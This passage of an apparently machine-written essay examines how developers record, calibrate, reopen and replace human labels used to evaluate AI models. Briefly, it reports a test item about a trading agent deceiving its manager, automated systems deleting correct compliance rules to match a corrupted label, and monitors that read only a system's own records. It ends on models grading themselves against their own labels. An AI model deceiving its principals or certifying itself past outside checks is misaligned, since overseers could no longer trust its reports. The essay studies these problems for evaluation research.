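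Developers should also keep each reviewer's original answer, because the software that turns answers into labels can make mistakes. When Shi and colleagues asked people for four true-or-false judgments about a culture, their software accepted only one answer format. It silently dropped 25.8% of the answers from people without AI help, but only 0.08% from people whom Gemini had helped with smaller questions, because their form limited what they could type. The lost answers accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit on that dataset. The researchers were able to recover 1,376 ratings because they still had the original text.

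Another problem was that some early ratings had no entry in the field for AI help, and the software treated a blank as "no help". This added the extra answers that had made the group without help look more accurate. The field needs a separate option for "unknown".

A reviewer's explanation can reveal an error that is hard to see from the label alone. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated systems that repeatedly rewrite an AI's instructions and keep whichever version scores best. Some used reference labels from contract reviewers, who had marked whether each clause broke a rule, highlighted the relevant text and explained their decision. The software that loaded these labels flipped some of them, and in one case the system then deleted correct compliance rules to match a corrupted label. A flipped label is fairly easy to spot if the reviewer's explanation supports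 the opposite answer.

The developer should record the reviewer's specific area of expertise, because the DeepFact reviewers had trouble even with specialties close to their own. If the reviewer has done known-answer checks on similar items, the developer should also record the reviewer's score on them.

The time spent on a label is the field most likely to mislead. A two-second label on a long document is suspicious, but a slow label isn't necessarily careful. In one item from Shi and colleagues' study, reviewers chose between two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. Three reviewers without help took 27 to 80 seconds and picked the reply that the user had preferred. Gemini gave three others smaller questions with the answers filled in, and they took 57 to 347 seconds and all picked the other reply. Across the study, large increases in time often brought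 no gain in accuracy.

Each label revision should be a new log entry that leaves earlier entries unchanged. Someone who scored a model against the label "safe" in February needs to be able to find out that the label changed in March, and why.

### When a model supplies the reference label

Wahi's study also shows why each label should be marked as coming from a person or a model. In one of its test sets, an automated judge rates the quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39.

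At the start of one experiment, a judge's ratings differed from the reference labels by 0.96 points on average, and most of that figure measures disagreement between two models. The labelling model's error on the 39 directories is probably larger than 0.3, because Wahi had tuned it on the engineers' 15. The two models may also share errors, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Wahi found that automated judges gave too much weight to tidy names and comments and too little to what the code would do when it ran.

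Wahi acknowledges that a model produced most of the ratings, and says the only alternative was to have no benchmark. That is a reasonable excuse for a small team. But the study's introduction mentions only expert human ratings, and the model's role is explained in a later section, so a hurried reader could easily be misled. If every label had a source field, anyone could calculate the judge's error separately for the 15 directories rated by humans and the 39 rated by the model. Fifteen directories are too few for a precise figure, but a large gap between the two results would be a warning.

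### Doubt about a fact and division over values

In the painkiller record, the reviewers answer separate questions about the dose, the policy and whether chatbots should give such advice. A single confidence number would mix these together. For example, a score of 0.6 for "safe" could mean that ten reviewers are each 60% sure the dose is right, which could be settled by looking it up. It could also mean that six reviewers are certain chatbots should answer such questions and four are certain they shouldn't, and looking up the dose wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

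*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction for medical images, between uncertainty that comes from the reviewers and uncertainty that comes from the image. Adding reviewers or training them better can reduce the first kind. The second remains, because a photograph of a skin lesion may not contain enough information to identify the disease.

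Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that votes alone often can't show whether experienced doctors disagree because a case is truly ambiguous or because nobody explained the categories properly. Votes alone often can't show whether a disagreement is about facts or values either, so a developer has to ask about each separately when collecting the labels. A response set can help with the value question, since a reviewer may find several answers reasonable.

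### Why stated confidence needs calibration

Reviewers often have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and other lesions, rose from 51% at the lowest confidence level (about what guessing would achieve) to 90% at the highest. An AI system was more accurate than the dermatologists when they were unsure, and less accurate when they were most confident.

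But "90% sure" doesn't mean that a reviewer is right 90% of the time, and it may mean different things to different people. Stutz and colleagues treated dermatologists' confidence ratings as too inconsistent to compare between doctors, and used only the order in which each doctor ranked the diagnoses. Calibration is the process of matching stated confidence to actual accuracy. Suppose a reviewer called Maya labels 200 known-answer checks and states her confidence each time:

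| Stated confidence | Checks | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 80% | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| 95% | 100 | 79 | 79% |

Maya is right 70% of the time, but her average confidence is 83.5%. The developer can correct for this by reading her "95%" as 79%, her "80%" as 65% and her "60%" as 55%.

This can change which label wins. Suppose Maya is 95% sure that an answer is safe, and Tom is 75% sure that it is unsafe. Tom is a modest person, and his checks show that he is right 88% of the time when he says 75%. If both labels were equally likely beforehand and their errors are independent, their stated confidence gives

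P(safe) = (0.95 × 0.25) / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75) ≈ 86%

With their actual accuracies, the result is

P(safe) = (0.79 × 0.12) / (0.79 × 0.12 + 0.21 × 0.88) ≈ 34%

Calibration corrects the confidence numbers but leaves them in the same order, so they separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Maya's score is about 0.62 both before and after the correction. A reviewer who said "70%" every time and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.5.

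Shi and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. For people, they used agreement within a group of three rather than individual reviewers' stated confidence, and the AUROC was 0.64. Three votes allow few levels of agreement, which probably lowered that score. None of these signals is strong, which helps explain why the researchers' rules for choosing between people and models gained so little.

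Their calibration also failed to carry over between tasks. Rescaling the models' confidence reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 4–9 percentage points across all datasets combined, but the gap stayed at 14–18 points within individual datasets. A model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another, and these errors cancel out when the datasets are combined. Calibration therefore needs checks from the same kind of task.

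Confidence should also be recorded separately for labels given with and without AI help. In one item, reviewers judged whether a trading agent had deceived its manager about an insider tip. Three people without help gave the reference answer, with confidence levels of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three who had seen Sonnet's suggestions gave the opposite answer, with confidence levels of 50%, 25% and 50%. Their low confidence showed some doubt that the labels alone did not. But confidence isn't reliable either, because people who worked through Gemini's smaller questions reported higher confidence than people without help, even though they caught fewer of the model's errors.

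Models' confidence ratings need the same scrutiny. Dolphin and Knowles asked three models to rate their confidence in their skin diagnoses from 1 to 5, and found that the ratings were too high and almost unrelated to how difficult the cases were.

### Partial labels

Sometimes a specialist can rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's problem isn't heart disease but not know what it is. This differs from a response set, in which the reviewer considers every remaining answer reasonable, because the cardiologist doesn't know which of the remaining answers is right. The record should list the excluded option, because a blank label would lose that information.

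Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, showed how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial labels. Suppose each question has four options, and specialists have ruled out one wrong option at random. When the model gives a wrong answer, it has a one-in-three chance of landing on the excluded option. If it picks the excluded option 5% of the time, it must be wrong about three times as often, or 15%. In general, with K options,

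accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option. Here q is 0.95, so the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

The calculation works only if the excluded option is chosen at random from the wrong ones. If specialists rule out the least plausible option instead, models will rarely pick it. A model that is wrong 15% of the time but picks that option only 1% of the time would appear to be wrong 3% of the time. Yin and colleagues avoid this by choosing an option at random and asking the relevant specialist whether it is the answer. They get a full label if the specialist says yes and a partial one otherwise.

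Specialists' mistakes also matter more than usual. If they wrongly exclude the right answer on 2% of questions, a perfect model will pick the excluded option on those questions and will seem to be wrong on 6%.

A partial label contains less information than a full one, so a developer needs more of them. To match the precision of n full labels takes

n × (1 + (K − 2) / A)

partial labels, where A is the model's accuracy. With four options and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many, which would rarely be worth the effort.

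Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. On medical exam questions, they estimated the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano from 300 partial labels. The estimate averaged 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with the full answer key. Its standard deviation was 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 full labels. The method did much worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries. Partial labels gave an accuracy of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, while full labels gave 19.4%. Combining a few full labels with many partial ones usually gave the most stable results.

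Yin and colleagues also used partial labels to guide two programs that design AI agents automatically. The resulting agents beat hand-designed methods on three benchmarks, but the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better, which may make the result look better than it is.

No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers made the partial labels from the answer keys, so the results confirm that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold. The experiments didn't test whether a cardiologist can reliably rule out heart disease, or what happens when two specialists' fields overlap.

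### Training with soft labels

A developer who has kept the individual votes can also train on them. If 7 of 10 reviewers prefer answer A to answer B, for example, the developer can use a soft label of 0.7 instead of a hard label that records only that A won.

A hard label pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reward model already gives to A winning. With a soft label the strength is 0.7 − P, which reaches zero when P is 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap g between the scores is then

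g = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

If the gap grows beyond 0.85, the soft label reduces it. At 0.85, the hard label still pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.3. That push never reaches zero, so only the end of training or the other training pairs limit how strongly the reward model favors A. The chatbot may then learn to optimize for a difference that three in ten reviewers didn't see or saw the other way round.

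Soft labels don't require new software. The developer can enter the ten votes as ten separate comparisons, seven won by A and three by B. Their gradients add up to exactly ten times the gradient from the soft label.

Ten votes give only a rough idea of what reviewers in general prefer. If seven of the ten favor A, the true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Unanimous votes pose another problem, because a soft label of 1 is the same as a hard label. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side. Seven out of ten then becomes 8 out of 12, which implies a log-odds gap of 0.69, and ten out of ten becomes 11 out of 12, which implies a gap of 2.4.

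Soft labels suit preferences better than facts. If 7 of 10 reviewers approve an answer with the wrong dose, a soft label still trains the reward model to favor the wrong dose, only less strongly than a hard label would. For the dose, the developer should use a probability based on the best evidence, such as the pharmacist's guideline, even if that evidence contradicts most of the votes.

Stutz and colleagues trained their skin classifiers on soft labels, but they were studying evaluation and didn't test whether soft labels worked better than hard ones. Lionetti and colleagues suggest that training on soft labels might help models handle ambiguous cases, but say the evidence for this is still missing.

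### Scoring models against uncertain labels

Uncertain labels can also change a model's test score. Stutz and colleagues studied a dataset in which dermatologists looked at photographs and ranked the likely diagnoses from 419 conditions. Earlier researchers had given each doctor's top choice a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, then treated the condition with the highest total weight as the truth.

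In one case, six dermatologists mostly hesitated between hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Hemangioma had the higher total. Two AI models each offered three possible diagnoses. Both included hemangioma, so both would get full marks under the old method, even though Model A left out melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all plausible given the doctors' rankings. The most probable condition was hemangioma in some sets and melanoma in others. They counted how often each AI model's list included the most probable condition. Model A scored 70%, and Model B, which had listed both, scored 100%. With a different statistical model, the scores were 52% and 99%.

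In at least a quarter of the dataset's cases, the top diagnosis was clearly uncertain. A model's accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which of the plausible answers the researchers used, and the old method's score was typically too high. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty on average, but many cases stayed uncertain.

The results depend on a setting in the statistical model for how much the researchers trust the doctors. If they set the trust high enough, all the uncertainty disappears. Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. This is more honest than picking one, but less convenient for anyone who wants a single score. They also assume that the doctors' errors are independent, so if most of the doctors made the same mistake, the model would still treat their answer as nearly certain.

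Lionetti and colleagues have a simpler method that uses the share of votes directly. If 6 of 10 experts see a disease in an image, the image counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. For example, if 10, 6 and 0 of 10 experts see a disease on three X-rays, the first two are positive under majority labels. One model ranks the X-rays in that order, and another swaps the first two. Both rank the two positive images above the negative one, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. With their soft version of AUROC, the first model scores 0.89, the highest possible score here, and the second scores 0.71.

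On real skin images and chest X-rays, the soft scores often changed the ranking of models. On a public leaderboard for detecting an enlarged heart, the first-place system dropped to sixth and the fourth-place system rose to first. But the two systems' ordinary scores were 0.947 and 0.943, and their soft scores were 0.832 and 0.836, so it would be fairer to call them tied under either method. When Lionetti and colleagues repeatedly resampled the experts' votes, the soft version of AUROC gave significantly more stable rankings on only three of nine tasks, while the soft version of another measure, average precision, did so on eight.

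When a question has a definite answer, soft scores can also penalize a model for being confident and correct. This happens if doctors are unsure about a lesion that a biopsy would show is cancer, and the model confidently ranks it as cancer. It is better to get the biopsy result, if one exists. Soft scores make more sense when there will never be any evidence beyond the image, or when reviewers differ over values.

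When voted labels hide disagreement among experts, a system can also be less reliable than promised. Some systems give a set of possible answers that should include the right one a fixed share of the time. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz et al. (2023) used voted labels for skin conditions to adjust such a system to reach 72%. When they compared its answers with what the experts had written, it fell short by 10% on average. Using the full range of expert opinions closed the gap.

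Even without these methods, a developer who has the individual votes can report accuracy separately for unanimous and divided items. A low score on the divided items is weak evidence about a model's skill, since even the radiologists in Elangovan and colleagues' study did not do much better than guessing on such items.

### Cost and reviewer privacy

Most of the record takes almost no extra work, because software can fill in the time, the instruction version, the source of the label and any AI output the reviewer saw. Confidence ratings and written reasons take more, because reviewers have to supply them. Suppose a project collects 10,000 labels at a minute each, or about 167 hours of work. Adding a three-second confidence rating to each label takes about 8 more hours, and adding a 45-second written reason takes 125. If reviewers write reasons only for the 5% of outputs they mark unsafe and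 a random 5% of the others, the reasons take about 12 hours.

Calibration may take the most time. Maya's 200 checks would take over three hours, and a project with 50 reviewers would need a separate set of results for each. Smaller projects could calibrate reviewers as a group, but that would treat Maya and Tom as if they meant the same thing by "95%".

A detailed record also reveals a lot about the people who made it. Shi and colleagues stored participants' Prolific identifiers alongside their ratings, without an explicit consent procedure or a privacy notice, and they list this among the study's shortcomings. They withheld the ratings to keep the participants anonymous, so other researchers can't fully check the results.

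Lionetti and colleagues think that publishing individual labels is usually low-risk if the reviewers are professionals who have consented, the identifiers are random, and the data doesn't closely link reviewers to institutions or times. That seems right for votes on X-rays, but less convincing for a record as detailed as the one for the painkiller answer. A colleague might recognize that reviewer from "hospital pharmacist", a time of day and a few sentences in a distinctive style. Answers to questions about values can also reveal a reviewer's politics or religion.

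The developer can keep the full record privately and publish less. A comparison like Dolphin and Knowles's would only need the doctors to be renumbered for each case, which reveals almost nothing about them. Estimating each reviewer's error rate requires an identifier that stays the same across items, but the identifier can be random, and a broad category such as "pharmacist" can replace a full job description. Written reasons need checking for personal details before publication.

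Reviewers should also know what the company will do with the record. If they expect a manager to punish slow work or low confidence, they have a reason to hurry and overstate their confidence. The extra fields would then be as unreliable as the labels.

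## When should a label stop being final, and what should take its place?

A detailed record lets a developer reopen a label, but reopening every label is impractical. In practice, developers usually recheck a label when a model gives a different answer. How much they should then doubt the label depends on how accurate the model and the reviewers are.

### When a model disagrees with a label

Suppose each item has a yes-or-no answer. Let a be the model's accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong, and assume for now that the model and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The label is the wrong one with probability ea, and the model is the wrong one with probability (1 − a)(1 − e). So when they disagree,

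P(label is wrong) = ea / (ea + (1 − a)(1 − e))

If 10% of the labels are wrong, this gives:

| Model's accuracy | Share of items in dispute | Chance that a disputed label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 31% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% |
| 99% | 11% | 92% |

The chance passes 50% when the model becomes more accurate than the labels. Treating labels as ground truth means setting e to zero, and the formula then gives zero however good the model is.

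The developer needs to know a, the model's accuracy, but can't measure it reliably by scoring the model against the labels in question. If 10% of those labels are wrong, a 95% accurate model scores only 86%. A developer who puts 86% into the formula gets a 41% chance that a disputed label is wrong, when the true figure is 68%, and will usually side with the label.

The disagreement rate also doesn't show whether the model or the labels are wrong more often. A 95% accurate model and labels with 10% errors disagree on 14% of items. A 90% accurate model and labels with 5% errors also disagree on 14%, but in that case a disputed label is wrong only 32% of the time. The developer can tell these cases apart by testing the reviewers and the model on the same items with known answers.

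People and models tend to make mistakes on the same items. In Shi and colleagues' study of ordinary reviewers, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was about 0.41. If the errors of the groups and Sonnet had been independent, exactly one of them would have been right on about 46% of items, and it would have been Sonnet 53% of the time. Because their errors overlapped, this happened on only 28% of items, but the share where Sonnet was right barely changed, at 55%.

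Shared errors matter more when the model is more accurate. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, 10% of labels are wrong, and both are wrong on 3.5% of items, instead of the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent. The model and the label then disagree on 8% of items instead of 14%, and the label is wrong in 81% of those disagreements. Disagreement is therefore a more reliable sign of a wrong label, but the model agrees with more than a third of the wrong labels, so disagreements don't reveal them.

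A model's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular item. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a Google DeepMind model at checking the same 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The model, which could search the web, attempted each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave its most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of reviewers 71.3%. On the others, the published figures imply about 92% for the model and 82% for the reviewers. If the model's errors and the reviewers' are independent, a human label that the model disputes has a 38% chance of being wrong in the low-confidence group and a 72% chance in the other.

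Jain and colleagues therefore used the reviewers' majority label when the model was unsure and the model's label otherwise. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, versus 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for the reviewers. They chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences, which may slightly inflate the result, but a range of other cutoffs also gave an improvement. Similar rules brought no gain on average across the tasks that Shi and colleagues tried, so developers should test such a rule on their own task before relying on it.

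### What each mistake costs

A label that is probably wrong may still be the safer one to act on. Suppose a reviewer marks an answer "unsafe" and a 95% accurate model calls it "safe". By the formula, the answer has a 68% chance of being safe. Now suppose that releasing an unsafe answer costs 10 units of harm and blocking a safe one costs 1:

- Keeping the label "unsafe" has an expected cost of 0.68 × 1 = 0.68.
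- Overruling it has an expected cost of 0.32 × 10 = 3.2.

So the label should stand, although it is more likely to be wrong than right. If a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, overruling "unsafe" is cheaper only when

P(safe) > M / (M + F)

which is 10/11, or 91%, in this example. With 10% label errors, the model would have to be about 99% accurate.

The same losses make it easy to overrule a label of "safe". If a model that is only 80% accurate calls the answer "unsafe", there is a 31% chance that the model is right. Releasing the answer would then lead to an average loss of 3.1, compared with 0.69 for blocking it.

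These figures assume that safe and unsafe answers are equally common. If only one answer in ten is unsafe, the answer in the first dispute is safe with 95% probability, because the probability that it is unsafe is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 and the probability that it is safe is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95. The expected loss is now 0.95 for keeping the label and 0.5 for overruling it. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how common unsafe answers are to apply the cost rule properly.

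The developer can also pay for adjudication. If it costs k, and the adjudicator is wrong with probability w whichever answer is right, the expected cost in the original example is

k + w × (0.68 + 3.2)

An adjudicator who is never wrong is worth paying for if k is below 0.68, the cost of keeping the label. One who is wrong 5% of the time is worth paying for if k is below 0.49. If a false alarm costs $20, that limit is just under $10, or about ten minutes of a specialist's time at $60 an hour. If an adjudicator is wrong more than 17.5% of the time, following their verdicts is worse than keeping the label, even if they work for free.

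How much an error matters also depends on how the label is used. On a benchmark, a wrong "unsafe" may distort scores about as much as a wrong "safe", so a 68% chance that the "unsafe" label is wrong is a good reason to stop marking models wrong on that item. But a moderator can reasonably keep the same answer blocked. A developer training a safety classifier can use a soft label that gives "unsafe" a 32% probability.

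### Four levels of trust

Calling every label either "ground truth" or "wrong" leaves no room for these differences. A developer could instead give each label one of four statuses, and decide in advance what will change it:

| Status | What belongs here | What lowers it | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | A result that doesn't rest on a reviewer's opinion, such as a biopsy, or an authorized ruling on what a rule means | Evidence that the test or source was faulty, or a change in the rule | A repaired test or a new ruling |
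| Presumed right | An ordinary label from a reviewer who does well on similar known-answer checks | A dispute worth adjudicating, a split vote, or a failed audit of the batch | An adjudicator's decision to uphold it |
| One piece of evidence | A label from an untested reviewer, or one in dispute | Signs that the reviewer was answering a question of taste | Adjudication, or good results on fresh checks |
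| Record of preference only | A choice between answers that nobody has checked for accuracy | Signs of a wrong click or an unfinished reading | Confirmation by the same reviewer |

A model's disagreement should not by itself reopen a final label. Otherwise a developer would have to defend a biopsy result every time a new model disagreed with it. Disagreement can reopen a label that the developer only presumed to be right, if the cost rule justifies another review. A preference never becomes a label of fact, no matter how many reviewers share it.

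In the record for the painkiller answer, each question would have its own status. The dose for a healthy adult is presumed right, and becomes final once someone confirms it in the current guideline. The labels on policy are only evidence until the policy team decides which version of the instructions applies. The reviewers' views on whether chatbots should answer such questions at all remain preferences.

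Sometimes a whole batch of labels should stop being final. Suppose a developer tolerates 5% errors, has specialists recheck 100 labels chosen at random, and finds 12 wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, a result that bad would occur less than 1% of the time, so it makes sense to treat the rest of the batch as evidence, not as final. The sample has to include labels that no model disputes.

Reviewers need more than a few correct answers after retraining to regain trust. If they still made errors on 5% of items, they would have about a 60% chance of getting ten random checks in a row right, so ten correct answers would show very little. They would have only about a 5% chance of getting 59 in a row right, which would make that result reasonable evidence that their error rate is now below 5%.

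Zhai and colleagues used similar statuses when they revised Humanity's Last Exam. They kept the 689 questions they couldn't settle as a separate group, with a description of what was uncertain about each. They also recorded the types of error they found, the history of each revision and the adjudicators' notes, which gives a specialist who joins later somewhere to start.

Software can make some changes to a label's status during training. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training language models with few labels, includes methods that retain, promote, reweight or replace labels as evidence comes in. One method labels a question with the majority answer from the model's own attempts, then tracks how often later attempts match it. It drops the label from training if that rate changes over time differently than it does for questions with verified answers. This is a sensible filter for model-generated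 labels, but it would be a weak reason to delete a specialist's label, because a correct answer to an unusual question could also follow an odd pattern.

### What can replace a reviewer's label

Once a label has lost its authority, the developer needs something better to put in its place. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sorts alternatives to item-by-item human labels by the source of their evidence. A program can reuse criteria that people wrote once, compare an answer with a stored reference, observe results in the outside world, or use statistics from the model itself. The practical options differ mainly in how they fail:

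| Replacement | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Whether code behaves as the tests require | The tests miss a fault or reject a good solution |
| Later outcomes | What happened after someone acted on an answer | Results come late and may have other causes |
| Formal proof checker | Whether each step of a proof follows from the assumptions | The formal statement differs from the intended question |
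| Adjudication | Which side of a dispute has better evidence | Both sides are wrong, or the adjudicator defers to one |
| Model-generated labels | What a model already treats as true | The model repeats its own mistakes |

Executable tests are easy to repeat, and fatigue or a confident tone doesn't affect their results. But their quality depends on the people or programs that wrote them, as the flawed coding benchmarks showed. Every new task also needs a new test, so automatic scoring doesn't remove the need for human work.

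Outcomes are often the best evidence about advice, because the person giving the advice doesn't control them. However, they may reveal only one kind of mistake. If a moderator blocks every answer labelled "unsafe", the company may eventually learn about dangerous answers that got through, but it can't tell how many of the blocked answers were safe, because nobody received them. Releasing a few blocked answers at random would let the company estimate that number, but this would be unacceptable for a question about drug doses.

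A formal proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a precise language. When it accepts a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows from the assumptions, but the problem may have been translated incorrectly into that language. For example, if someone accidentally writes assumptions that contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof that establishes nothing about the original problem. The label "proved" can therefore be final for the formal statement, but a mathematician still needs to confirm that the statement matches the problem.

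Adjudication works on a wider range of questions, including the scattered research claims in the DeepFact study. It works best when the adjudicator sees both sides' evidence without knowing which side's evidence came from the model. For accuracy, a developer should look for a replacement that makes errors for different reasons than the reviewers do.

### Labels that a model makes for itself

The cheapest replacement is labels from the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found that training on such labels can work better than training on labels from crowd workers. They used pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants.

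Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that fit together. It gives each possible set of labels the score

score = α × predictability − contradictions

To measure predictability, the researchers hide each label in turn, show the model all the others, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the hidden labels. Contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both marked "true". Without the contradiction term, the method could score well by giving every item the same label. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

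Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search goes step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. Pick another item, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
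5. Return to step 2. The search can revisit earlier items, so it can correct its first random labels.

The researchers then trained or prompted a model with the finished labels and tested it on new items:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with crowd workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | not tested |
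| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | not tested |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | not tested | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not in this comparison |

The third row compares ICM labels with crowd workers' labels. Each crowd label used for training came from one person, while the correct answers in the test were the majority votes of four people. So a model trained on ICM labels predicted the human majority better than one trained on individual workers' labels. This is good evidence against treating a single crowd worker's label as ground truth, but it doesn't show that the model judges helpfulness better than people do, because the test measured agreement with people's votes.

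The blog posts are a better test of whether a model can outdo reviewers, because the bloggers reported their own gender. Five hired reviewers identified it correctly about 60% of the time, far less often than the model did.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of answers without human help, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built from Anthropic's high-quality human labels. They then graded both assistants with a stronger reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus. The two did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

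On a separate test of the reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained on 5,000 ICM labels. Careful human labels were still worth having, even though ICM labels worked as well for training the assistant.

ICM can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. To show this, the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and gave the model no description of it. ICM did no better than guessing. The same would happen with a company policy that the model had never been given.

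### How well the result has held up

Some colleagues of the original researchers soon found simpler explanations for part of the success. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and others gave models a few examples with random labels. Depending on the task, this alone closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Even wrongly labelled examples seem to indicate what kind of question is being asked. Reusing the model's predictions as new examples and removing contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap.

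They also found a flaw in the test on common misconceptions. ICM's check for contradictions used the answer key to decide which answers had to share a label. For example, the key marks "London", "Rome" and "Moscow" as wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest non-capital city, so the check forced the method to label them all true or all false. If the model recognized one as wrong, it could label the others correctly without judging them. The method therefore reached the 90.9% in the table with help from an answer key it was supposed to do without.

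Correct labels regained their advantage with larger training sets. When the researchers went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on reference labels gained around 10 points, while their label-free methods mostly gained less or collapsed. They didn't test ICM at that size. When they ran the original ICM code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had finished 256 items, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

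In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods related to ICM under harder conditions, including the reuse of a model's own predictions, but didn't test ICM itself. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. They also asked whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

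In another test, the methods had to recognize malicious computer commands after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe. None of the methods that relied on those examples scored an AUROC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about maths problems with definite answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that people may not notice such failures, because they would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

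*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both the successes and the failures. Making labels coherent improves accuracy if the pretrained model's expectations already approximate the real data well. If the model has learned a popular falsehood along with everything people say to support it, the falsehood will be coherent too.

The same limit appears in methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied training that uses a model's confidence, or the majority answer among its attempts, in place of a correct answer. If 60% of the attempts at a question give one answer, rewarding that answer makes it more common, until nearly every attempt gives it. Accuracy on the question then rises to nearly 100% if the answer is right and falls to nearly zero if it is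 wrong. With every such method they tested, performance rose at first and later collapsed, although training on small datasets could avoid the collapse. Rewards from an outside check did not show this pattern in early tests, which used problems where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

Model-made labels can be useful without being very accurate. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained models to score each step of a solution without any human labels. These models performed competitively with ones trained on experts' labels, even though they didn't always locate the wrong step. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments and reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

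A developer has good reason to try model-made labels for training, and to set aside some human-checked items to test whether those labels help. Model-made labels are much less suitable for settling a disagreement between a reviewer and a similar model. If another version of the same model also disagrees with the reviewer, that adds little independent evidence that the reviewer is wrong.

### Would this let models certify themselves?

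One could accept the arithmetic and still object that if a model's disagreement can demote a human label, and a model's label can replace it, models may end up being graded against their own labels. Each correction makes the reference labels more like the model's, which raises the model's score, and the higher score justifies more corrections.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this worry more precise in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They use "anchor" to mean the point where trusted outside information enters a system. Suppose two runs of an AI system leave identical internal records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the records has to give the same verdict on both runs, so it must be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help.

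Their example is a reference in a scientific paper. An invented reference can have authors, a title, a journal and a year, just like a real one, so the only way to identify it is to search the literature. They report that early in 2026 about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist.

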